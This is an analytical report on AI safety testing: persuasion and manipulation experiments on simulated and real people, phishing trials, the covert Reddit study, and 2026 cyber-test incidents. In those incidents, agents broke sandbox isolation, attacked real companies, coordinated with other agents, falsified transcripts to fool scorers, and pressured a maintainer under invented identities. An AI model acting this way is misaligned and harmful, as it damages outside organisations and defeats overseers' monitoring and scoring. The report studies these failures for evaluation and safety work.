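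Organisers also control who takes part. Active Site's volunteers gave written consent and completed safety training, and an ethics board approved the protocol. Amazon's team asked more than 2,000 registrants about their citizenship and any military or organisational affiliation, then checked them by hand, mainly to confirm that they had the right amount of training. Careful selection makes a trial less likely to train somebody dangerous, but it also makes the participants less like real attackers. A paid student whose trial ends after eight weeks has no reason to keep trying for a year, as an attacker might. Amazon gave its participants a page-long profile of an imaginary attacker to role-play, which may have made their plans more realistic but can't have given them an attacker's persistence.

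An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the Active Site results and authorised their release. The board included representatives of two of the funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies with an obvious interest in the findings. Zhang and colleagues left out any operational detail that could help somebody misuse their work.

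These omissions are sensible, but they can hide mistakes. The researchers who corrected Active Site's figures could read the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. Anyone with only the summary would still believe that 56 of 60 people had chosen the right materials. In a trial closer to a real weapon, such conversations would be the most dangerous records to release. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that an independent body see the full records of sensitive tests, but that body could catch such an error only if it had time to read them line by line.

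Governments can also test models in classified settings, where cleared staff can compare a model's answers with secret information. This matters most for nuclear weapons, because graders without clearance may not know whether a technical answer is right. In Amazon's nuclear scenario, people planned how to smuggle material rather than how to design a weapon, which avoided this problem. Classified testers can ask about weapon design directly, but outsiders then can't see the questions, the grading or, often, the score, and have to take the conclusion on trust. Cleared weapons specialists can judge whether a model's answer is correct and dangerous, but their expertise makes it hard for them to judge what an untrained person would have done with it.

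## Persuasion experiments on simulated, consenting and unwitting people

A persuasion test on real people can cause the harm it measures. The tester wants to know whether the model can change what a person believes or does, and if the model does this by manipulation, the change is itself the harm. Cyber and weapons tests can avoid this by using harmless substitutes, such as a cyber range in place of a company's network or a safe laboratory task in place of making a weapon.

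*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which changes minds by giving people facts and reasons they can examine for themselves. Manipulation gets around a person's reasoning, for example by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias. The paper treats manipulation as a harm even when it fails, because it undermines people's ability to decide for themselves. If it succeeds, it may also lead them to decide against their own interests.

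Testers can limit these harms by choosing whom the model tries to persuade. The target can be another model, a person who has agreed to take part in a study, or a person who does not know about the study. The less a human target knows, the more closely the test resembles real manipulation and the harder it is to justify.

### Models persuading other models

OpenAI built two games in which a second model plays the target. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to persuade the target to donate money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the target to say a codeword without noticing. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its MakeMePay games, according to Vellum, and succeeded in 72% of its MakeMeSay games, according to Schmalbach. Both rates were the highest of any model OpenAI tested in early 2025.

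Nobody loses money in these games, and a tester can run hundreds of them. The games can also include manipulation that would be unethical to try on people. But the tester has to show that the games measure a general skill and that the second model reacts as a person would.

The evidence for a general persuasion skill is weak. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran OpenAI's two games and seven other automated tests on the same 15 models. On the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. With only 15 models, the correlation between any two tests is imprecise, but noise in the scores is unlikely to explain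 the weak agreement overall.

Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt, so a low score can mean either that a model is bad at manipulation or that it refused. Most refusals came on the manipulation tests, often from the more capable models, and refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter.

Testers can also directly measure a model's willingness to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025) recorded whether models would try to persuade a simulated person on topics such as conspiracy theories and radicalisation. Many models often tried, even on subjects where they always refused direct requests for help. Because the test counts attempts, it matters less whether the simulated person would really have changed their mind.

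### Whether simulated people react like real ones

In one direct comparison, simulated people were easier to persuade than real ones. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tried to persuade about 1,200 American adults to behave in more environmentally friendly ways. They repeated the experiment on 1,200 simulated people with the same traits as the real participants, and on another 1,200 with invented profiles. Both simulated groups changed their views significantly, while the real people hardly changed theirs. The simulations based on real participants came closer to the human results but still exaggerated the effect.

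*Ψ-Bench* (2026) gives a more favourable result. People described themselves and then debated a persuasive model, which also debated simulations built from their descriptions. The conversations with real people scored 4.94 for persuasive effect, and those with simulations scored 4.77. Another model assigned these scores after reading the conversations, and its similar ratings are weaker evidence than a measured change in what people believed.

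The choice of simulator also affects how realistically a simulated target resists persuasion. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real replies to a chatbot with simulated replies at the same point in the conversation. Real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after the chatbot challenged their position and 8.2% of the time after it agreed with them. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time whether the chatbot had challenged it or agreed with it. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted to agreement and disagreement much as real users did.

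Simulated targets can even change how the model under test behaves. In Google DeepMind's work, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute to differences in how the two groups converse. Simulation can therefore distort measurements of how willing a model is to manipulate, as well as how well it succeeds. For now, simulated targets are useful for finding models that deserve a closer look, but developers cannot use the scores to determine how many real people a model would persuade.

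*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested whether a lesson on how language models work makes people harder to persuade. In a version of MakeMePay, human participants took the second model's place and had pretend money to give away. Across three scenarios, the lesson reduced the odds of successful persuasion by 42%, though the result was barely statistically significant. Pretend money protects participants from real losses, but they may be more generous with it than with their own.

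### Political conversations with volunteers

The largest experiments on real people concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. All participants gave informed consent, and review boards at Oxford, MIT and AISI approved the research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to change their view, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

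The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in a typical set-up they moved opinion 9.4 points more than in the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Instructing the model to offer facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy they tried, including storytelling and moral appeals. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than a point.

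The team's automated fact-checking, which it compared with the work of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate. The remaining claims, roughly 89,000 across about 91,000 conversations, amount to nearly one inaccurate claim per conversation. When the team told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Participants agreed to discuss politics with a machine, but it is less clear that they agreed to hear false political claims.

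The experiment also produced more persuasive systems. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 of the conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one the model rated highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Like OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss, the work created the dangerous capability it was measuring, in this case using the participants' own reactions as training data.

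A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. This is important evidence, because an effect that disappeared overnight would be much less of a threat. It also means the researchers changed some people's political opinions for at least a month. If a debriefing had completely reversed the effect straight after the conversation, there would have been nothing left to measure. The issues were politically balanced, so the experiment did not push everyone towards the same party, but that does not help anyone who came away with a false belief.

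Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer and compared AI with human persuaders. In 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI did better than every human group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
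| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's speed seems to explain most of the lead. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours practising against it and studying its replies.

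Among the people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the shift due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether participants felt their partner had lied. A debriefing that only tells people they were talking to a persuasive AI would therefore not help them work out which claims to discard.

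The same team found a harmless way to measure a real action. At the end of a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But generosity towards a well-known charity may be a poor predictor of whether the same model could talk someone into a fraudulent investment.

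### Invented charities, funds and supplements

Google DeepMind tried to study something closer to harmful manipulation without letting anyone suffer its consequences. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a version with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

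The researchers made up every option that participants could choose. In the finance studies, people believed they were trying out an investment platform, and could stake a small bonus on a fund that did not exist. In the policy studies, they could donate their bonus to an invented non-profit. They could not leave the browser window to look it up. A review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it.

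In the policy studies, the version instructed to manipulate used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. But the two versions usually had similar effects on people, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. Counting manipulative replies, which a tester can do without measuring anyone's beliefs, is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether people changed their minds.

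The AI had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. In one of the health comparisons, people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read cards. This may be due as much to the cards as to the model, since the health cards resembled customer reviews and worked unusually well on their own. The cards in every study favoured one side, so the results measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, but not the effect of the reading itself.

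Responses in India also differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing in the places and fields where people will use a model. This would make the results more accurate, but it would mean trying to manipulate thousands more people for each new model. Their experiments also covered only single, low-stakes conversations, so they did not test whether a model could exploit someone's loneliness over several months.

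### Phishing volunteers who expected ordinary emails

A phishing email tricks its reader into clicking a link or giving away information. Researchers can measure the click and step in before anything worse happens, which makes phishing easier to test safely than political persuasion.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, emailed 101 volunteers, mostly from universities. The volunteers took part in return for a $5 gift card or donation and expected targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would be phishing attempts or that the researchers would record their clicks. A university review board examined the plan beforehand, and everyone received a full debriefing.

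| Who wrote the email | People who clicked |
|---|---|
| Existing spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so a rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The trial shows that AI-written emails worked much better than the spam, but it is too small to show that AI was as good as the experts. The rates may also be too low, because only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their reward within a week, and some of the others may not have been reading their email.

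In a second trial, Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older people in California who had given informed consent to a study of behaviour around emails. Twelve of them, or 11%, clicked at least once. Each click immediately opened a debriefing page that explained the study, and several people said it had made them more alert to fraud. The click rate was much lower than in the first trial, but the AI emails in that trial drew on research into each recipient, so the difference does not show that older people are more careful than students.

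Counting clicks also overstates the damage, because some people who click would become suspicious at the next step and close the page. To find out how many would hand over a password or money, the researchers would have had to continue the deception, which would have made the trial much harder to defend.

### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments in these debates between November 2024 and March 2025, without anyone on the forum knowing. The team wanted to find out whether AI could change the minds of people who thought they were talking to another person.

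The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. BGR's *Researchers ran an unauthorized AI experiment on Redditors* (2025) adds that the AI tailored the comments to the people it addressed. The AI also invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

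The researchers defended the study by saying they had read every comment before posting it to make sure none was harmful or unethical. Their university initially stood by its approval of the study, although Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher received a warning. Checking the comments does not answer the main complaint, because even a polite, reasonable comment is deceptive if its supposed author never existed. Readers may have confided in that invented person, or given their opinion extra weight because of what the person claimed to have suffered.

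The forum's moderators learned of the study only when the researchers contacted them as "part of a disclosure step" (quoted in Ho, 2025). The moderators called it "psychological manipulation" of people who had not agreed to it, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. They did not object to research in general. Administrata notes that they had helped more than a dozen academic teams and had no complaint about an OpenAI experiment that used an offline archive of the forum.

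Reddit's chief lawyer called the study "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university then told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Forum members bore the risk of the experiment, but the public did not get the findings that were supposed to justify it.

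People can also become unwitting targets of persuasion during tests meant to measure something else. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that during an AISI cyber test in July 2026, an agent pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code.

### Whether consent spoils the measurement

The case for deceiving participants is strongest in phishing studies, because phishing works only on people who are not looking for it. Heiding and colleagues judged that labelling their emails would have made the volunteers suspicious and skewed the results. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their volunteers were still unusually careful, because they knew they were in a study and received several emails within a few days. A developer who relied on the study's 11% figure could underestimate the danger of a release, which would reach far more people than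 a secret experiment.

Consent can make a model look less persuasive than it is in some tasks, but in political persuasion it may make the model look more persuasive. People in the 2026 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation, and the researchers doubt that many would do so outside a paid survey. They also warn that people who would never sign up might respond differently.

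None of the trials described here sent the same messages to people who had consented and people who had not, so the size of the distortion is unknown. One part of it may be small, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. If that holds for conversations too, researchers lose little by telling people they are talking to a machine, and the Zurich team's most basic deception was unnecessary.

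Volunteers can also agree to take part without knowing exactly what the researchers will measure, as they did in the phishing trials and Google DeepMind's studies. Some bias remains, but the researchers know whom they deceived and can correct false beliefs afterwards. They cannot do that in a public forum for people who read a comment and never replied. The forum's users were also not a typical sample, because people go there to hear opposing views.

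On this evidence, hiding a test's purpose from volunteers is often justified if the possible loss is small and a debriefing follows. Experimenting on people who haven't agreed to take part is not justified, because it deceives them for an uncertain gain in accuracy. A tester who suspects that volunteers were too cautious can treat the result as a lower bound and add a safety margin, as with other capability tests.

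### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In February 2025, persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI rated before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) rated the model's persuasion risk Medium, the highest level at which the company's rules then allowed a release. Two months later, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other areas of capability.

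The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. According to I-COM's *OpenAI*, the company deals with persuasion through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and looks for violations after release. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory problem. The 2025 framework still seems to be in force, since ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in July 2026 that OpenAI's safety standards page still referred to it.

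The experiments give OpenAI some support. A shift of 12.9 points that falls to 1.9 within a year is not obviously severe or irreversible, and automated tests that rank different models as most persuasive are a poor basis for deciding on a release. But those figures come from people who had only a few conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues think the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Akbulut and colleagues point out that a small harm to each person can add up to a large one for society.

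Other developers and regulators still treat persuasion as a risk to assess. Google DeepMind included results on manipulation in its documents for Gemini 3 Pro. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the developers of the most capable models to assess harmful manipulation. Monitoring after release avoids experiments on volunteers and can catch a banned political campaign. But it does not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and relying on it means that ordinary users are the first people to face a more persuasive model, without a consent form or a debriefing.

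## Incident reports from 2026: cyber tests that reached real targets

Like the forum members in the Zurich experiment, the organisations that AI agents attacked during cyber tests in 2026 never agreed to take part. The best-documented cases come from three sets of tests. At OpenAI, agents broke out of an environment that should have isolated them. In exercises that Irregular built for several AI companies, an internet connection was open by mistake. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose but did not monitor their use of it closely enough. Stronger isolation would have helped OpenAI, and checking the connection would have helped Irregular, but neither would have helped AISI.

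### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built the tasks from real flaws that developers had already fixed. The agent receives a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw, and it must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag.

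Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. The sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software for agents to install. On 8 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents began exploiting a flaw in that service and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host material about their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process its users' datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

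During the attack, the agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and used an account belonging to a customer of another firm, which OpenAI does not name. Modal's technology chief told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI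 had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the attacking agents wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag without doing the task, but they believed a second check would catch them, so they attacked a real company to get around it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running that check.

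OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI fixed that weakness, but the leaders of incident response did not understand why the messages mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

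Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not investigate until 19 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own systems. Staff linked those agents to the Hugging Face break-in a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

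### The open connection in Irregular's exercises

Irregular had built capture-the-flag exercises in which Anthropic's Claude agents attacked a fictional target. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, so it did not have to break out of the test environment. The instructions also did not limit where it could look for the flag.

Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own records. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs.

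| Model | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran, then used one security company's credentials to enter its systems |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped on realising that it was real |
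| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Nobody noticed these attacks while they were happening. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and when Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in late July, the two it could reach had not detected anything. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records for METR. The first review had missed it because it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of runs with internet access.

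Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is fairly reassuring, but Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true.

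Irregular's environment also caused problems for other customers. Irregular had checked that the fictional company's name did not belong to a real business, but missed a little-known website. Models from "a few" customers, which Irregular does not name, mistook that site for part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) confirms in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that one of its models exploited a basic weakness in a real website with the same name as the target. The model also found and used credentials to operate the site.

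Irregular says that all the later disclosures by its customers concern one underlying issue, which began with a single test scenario. This fits OpenAI's case and the four Opus 4.7 runs, but it is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular may be counting the fault in the internet controls, while Anthropic is counting the exercises in which that fault did damage. Counting each company's announcement as a separate fault would therefore overstate the number of faults, but treating them all as one incident would hide how many organisations an agent attacked.

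### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The models had open internet access and ran without their developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came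 close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on somebody being careful.

The agents were also supposed to work separately, but one posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. But the alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring for the test itself.

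| | OpenAI | Irregular's exercises for Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | No direct access | None | Open |
| What failed | Agents broke the isolation | A misconfiguration left the connection open | Nobody monitored the agents live |
| Time until the tester noticed | 11 days | Up to seven months | 3 days |
| What led to the discovery | An alert about OpenAI's own systems | A review of old records | An alert about outgoing data |

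Sealing off a test can make its operators less watchful. Anthropic and Irregular thought their agents were offline, so they had little reason to look for attacks on outsiders, and their agents' attacks went unnoticed the longest.

At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Even AISI's three days would have been too slow there, and a team that reviewed its records every morning could have missed the whole escalation.

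### Why nobody can combine the rates

AISI's overall rate is almost 2,000 times as high as Anthropic's.

| Source | Incidents | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Irregular | Not stated | Advanced simulations | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| AISI, all models | 10 runs | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 runs | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

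Much of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to somebody's systems, while AISI counted any action outside the test's limits, including registering accounts with outside services. AISI would probably have reported far fewer cases by Anthropic's stricter standard.

The totals differ just as much. All of AISI's agents had open internet access, while Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which Claude *could* have obtained it. If the connection was open in only 1% of those runs, the rate among them would be about 1 in 235, a hundred times the published figure. Anthropic's total also leaves out the runs that its first search missed, including the one with the Opus 4.6 incident.

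Some of the same runs probably appear in both Irregular's figures and Anthropic's, so adding the two would count them twice. The runs also weren't always independent. AISI's agents used what earlier agents had left behind, and at OpenAI, 700 agents joined what was really one attack. Counting that attack as one incident would give a very different rate from counting it as 700. Pooling Anthropic's figures with AISI's gives 16 runs in 141,128, or about 1 in 8,800. That rate is far too low for an agent with open internet access and a hard task, and it is no use to a tester whose environment is properly sealed.

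Comparisons within AISI's exercise are more useful, because the models had similar tasks and the same access. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models never did in their 44 runs. If the runs had been independent, chance would rarely produce such a large gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They were not fully independent, so the exact rates deserve little weight, but the choice of model evidently made a difference.

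### What made the incidents more likely

All of these tests ran without the filters that block hacking in released products. Wang and colleagues' results show why testers remove them. GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks with the filters off, but made no progress on any task with OpenAI's default filters on. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

Testers also leave out protections other than filters. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software from its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. If the models can still solve as many tasks with these additions, leaving them out removed a great deal of protection without helping OpenAI measure what the models can do.

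Unclear scope contributed most in Irregular's exercises. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. Anthropic later replayed parts of these runs with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, and Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. AISI's instructions listed the networks agents could attack and several they could not, but did not specify what agents were allowed to do on the internet, because AISI had thought it unnecessary to tell a model with safety training not to deceive strangers.

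OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though the task clearly told them to use only the specified flaw. Many recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. A few held back from particular actions, and at least one refused to take part, but over 90% of the agents that had been active on the message board before the attack quickly joined it.

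Many of those agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI found that no model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Similarly, Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model both had trouble reaching their fictional targets before they attacked real ones. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. The faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation, since AISI saw the same behaviour in runs with correct ones.

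Long runs gave agents more time to look for workarounds. OpenAI found that the more reasoning its agents did, the more likely they were to join the message board, and Anthropic's seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Short runs can lead testers to underestimate a model, but an agent with an impossible task and a large budget will use most of that budget on things the tester never intended to measure.

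### How many ExploitGym tasks are impossible

Wijk and colleagues give a higher figure than OpenAI's 22%. They write that the ExploitGym team estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit with the intended flaw. The team's paper, by Wang and colleagues, does not include this estimate. It says only that some failures may come from flaws that nobody could exploit, and that the team does not have a known solution for every task.

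The 30–40% figure seems to come from *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post that Wijk and colleagues link to. The blogger emailed the ExploitGym team, who estimated that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard configuration, leaving 30–40% that are not. The team knows the tasks best, but its estimate was informal, and nobody has published a task-by-task count.

The estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible also seems to conflict with OpenAI's results. It implies that between 269 and 359 tasks are impossible, but OpenAI's models failed only 198, so they would have answered at least 71 supposedly impossible tasks correctly. The estimate may be too high. But both figures could be right, because Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if the *specified* flaw cannot lead to the flag, and an agent may still get the flag in some other way. If OpenAI was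 not checking how agents got their answers, it would have counted those answers as correct.

### How impossible tasks and stolen answers distort a score

Impossible tasks make a model look weaker than it is. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17%. If only 60–70% of the tasks are solvable, it solved 25–29% of the solvable ones. The ranking of models may still be accurate, since they all faced the same tasks, but a company that uses a fixed score as its danger threshold could set it too high.

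Impossible tasks can also penalise good judgement. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. They may sometimes have been right, but the test gives them zero either way, the same score as a model that worked for two hours and learned nothing.

An answer obtained in the wrong way distorts the score in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues recorded both how often a model retrieved the flag and how often it did so by using the intended flaw:

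| Model | Flags retrieved | Flags retrieved through the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |

Mythos Preview is 8% ahead of GPT-5.5 by total flags and 31% ahead by intended solutions alone. Many of the extra flags in these runs still demonstrated skill, because the models had found and exploited other flaws by themselves. OpenAI's agents, however, found a way to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything. An agent that submitted those flags could have scored 100% in a test that checked nothing else, and the score would not have measured its skill at exploitation.

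Wang and colleagues guard against this by having AI judges read the record of each successful run. One judge agreed with human reviewers in all 58 cases used to check it. But this works only if the record is accurate. In OpenAI's incident, agents had falsified results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, seemingly meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. A judge that relies on the transcript will be of little use if agents learn to falsify it well.

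OpenAI probably learned more about its models' hacking ability from the breach than from the scores, since Hugging Face was a real company with real defences. The breach is still a poor measurement, because hundreds of agents shared their discoveries over several days and nobody can tell from the outcome what one agent would have achieved alone.

### Operational failure or misalignment

The companies' explanations have changed since July. Anthropic first called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs the agent). The instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation, Claude had repeatedly said so itself, and it had attacked what it took to be part of the exercise. On this account, the people who left the connection open were mainly at fault.

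Anthropic withdrew much of that defence in a later assessment. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It identifies two kinds of misalignment in the incidents: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

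The strongest evidence comes from tests in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its run and changed the signs of whether it was on the real internet. When the signs pointed more clearly to the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when they were unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the rest of the run, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could evidently read the signs correctly, but did not do so when it had a task to finish.

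In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model, the research model, had stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. In similar experiments, the company reran the model from points in the same run, and the model usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

Anthropic still partly accepts the operational explanation, believing that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been offline as planned. It also found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own, coordinating with other agents or hiding evidence. The revised account is more credible than the original because it goes against the company's own interest.

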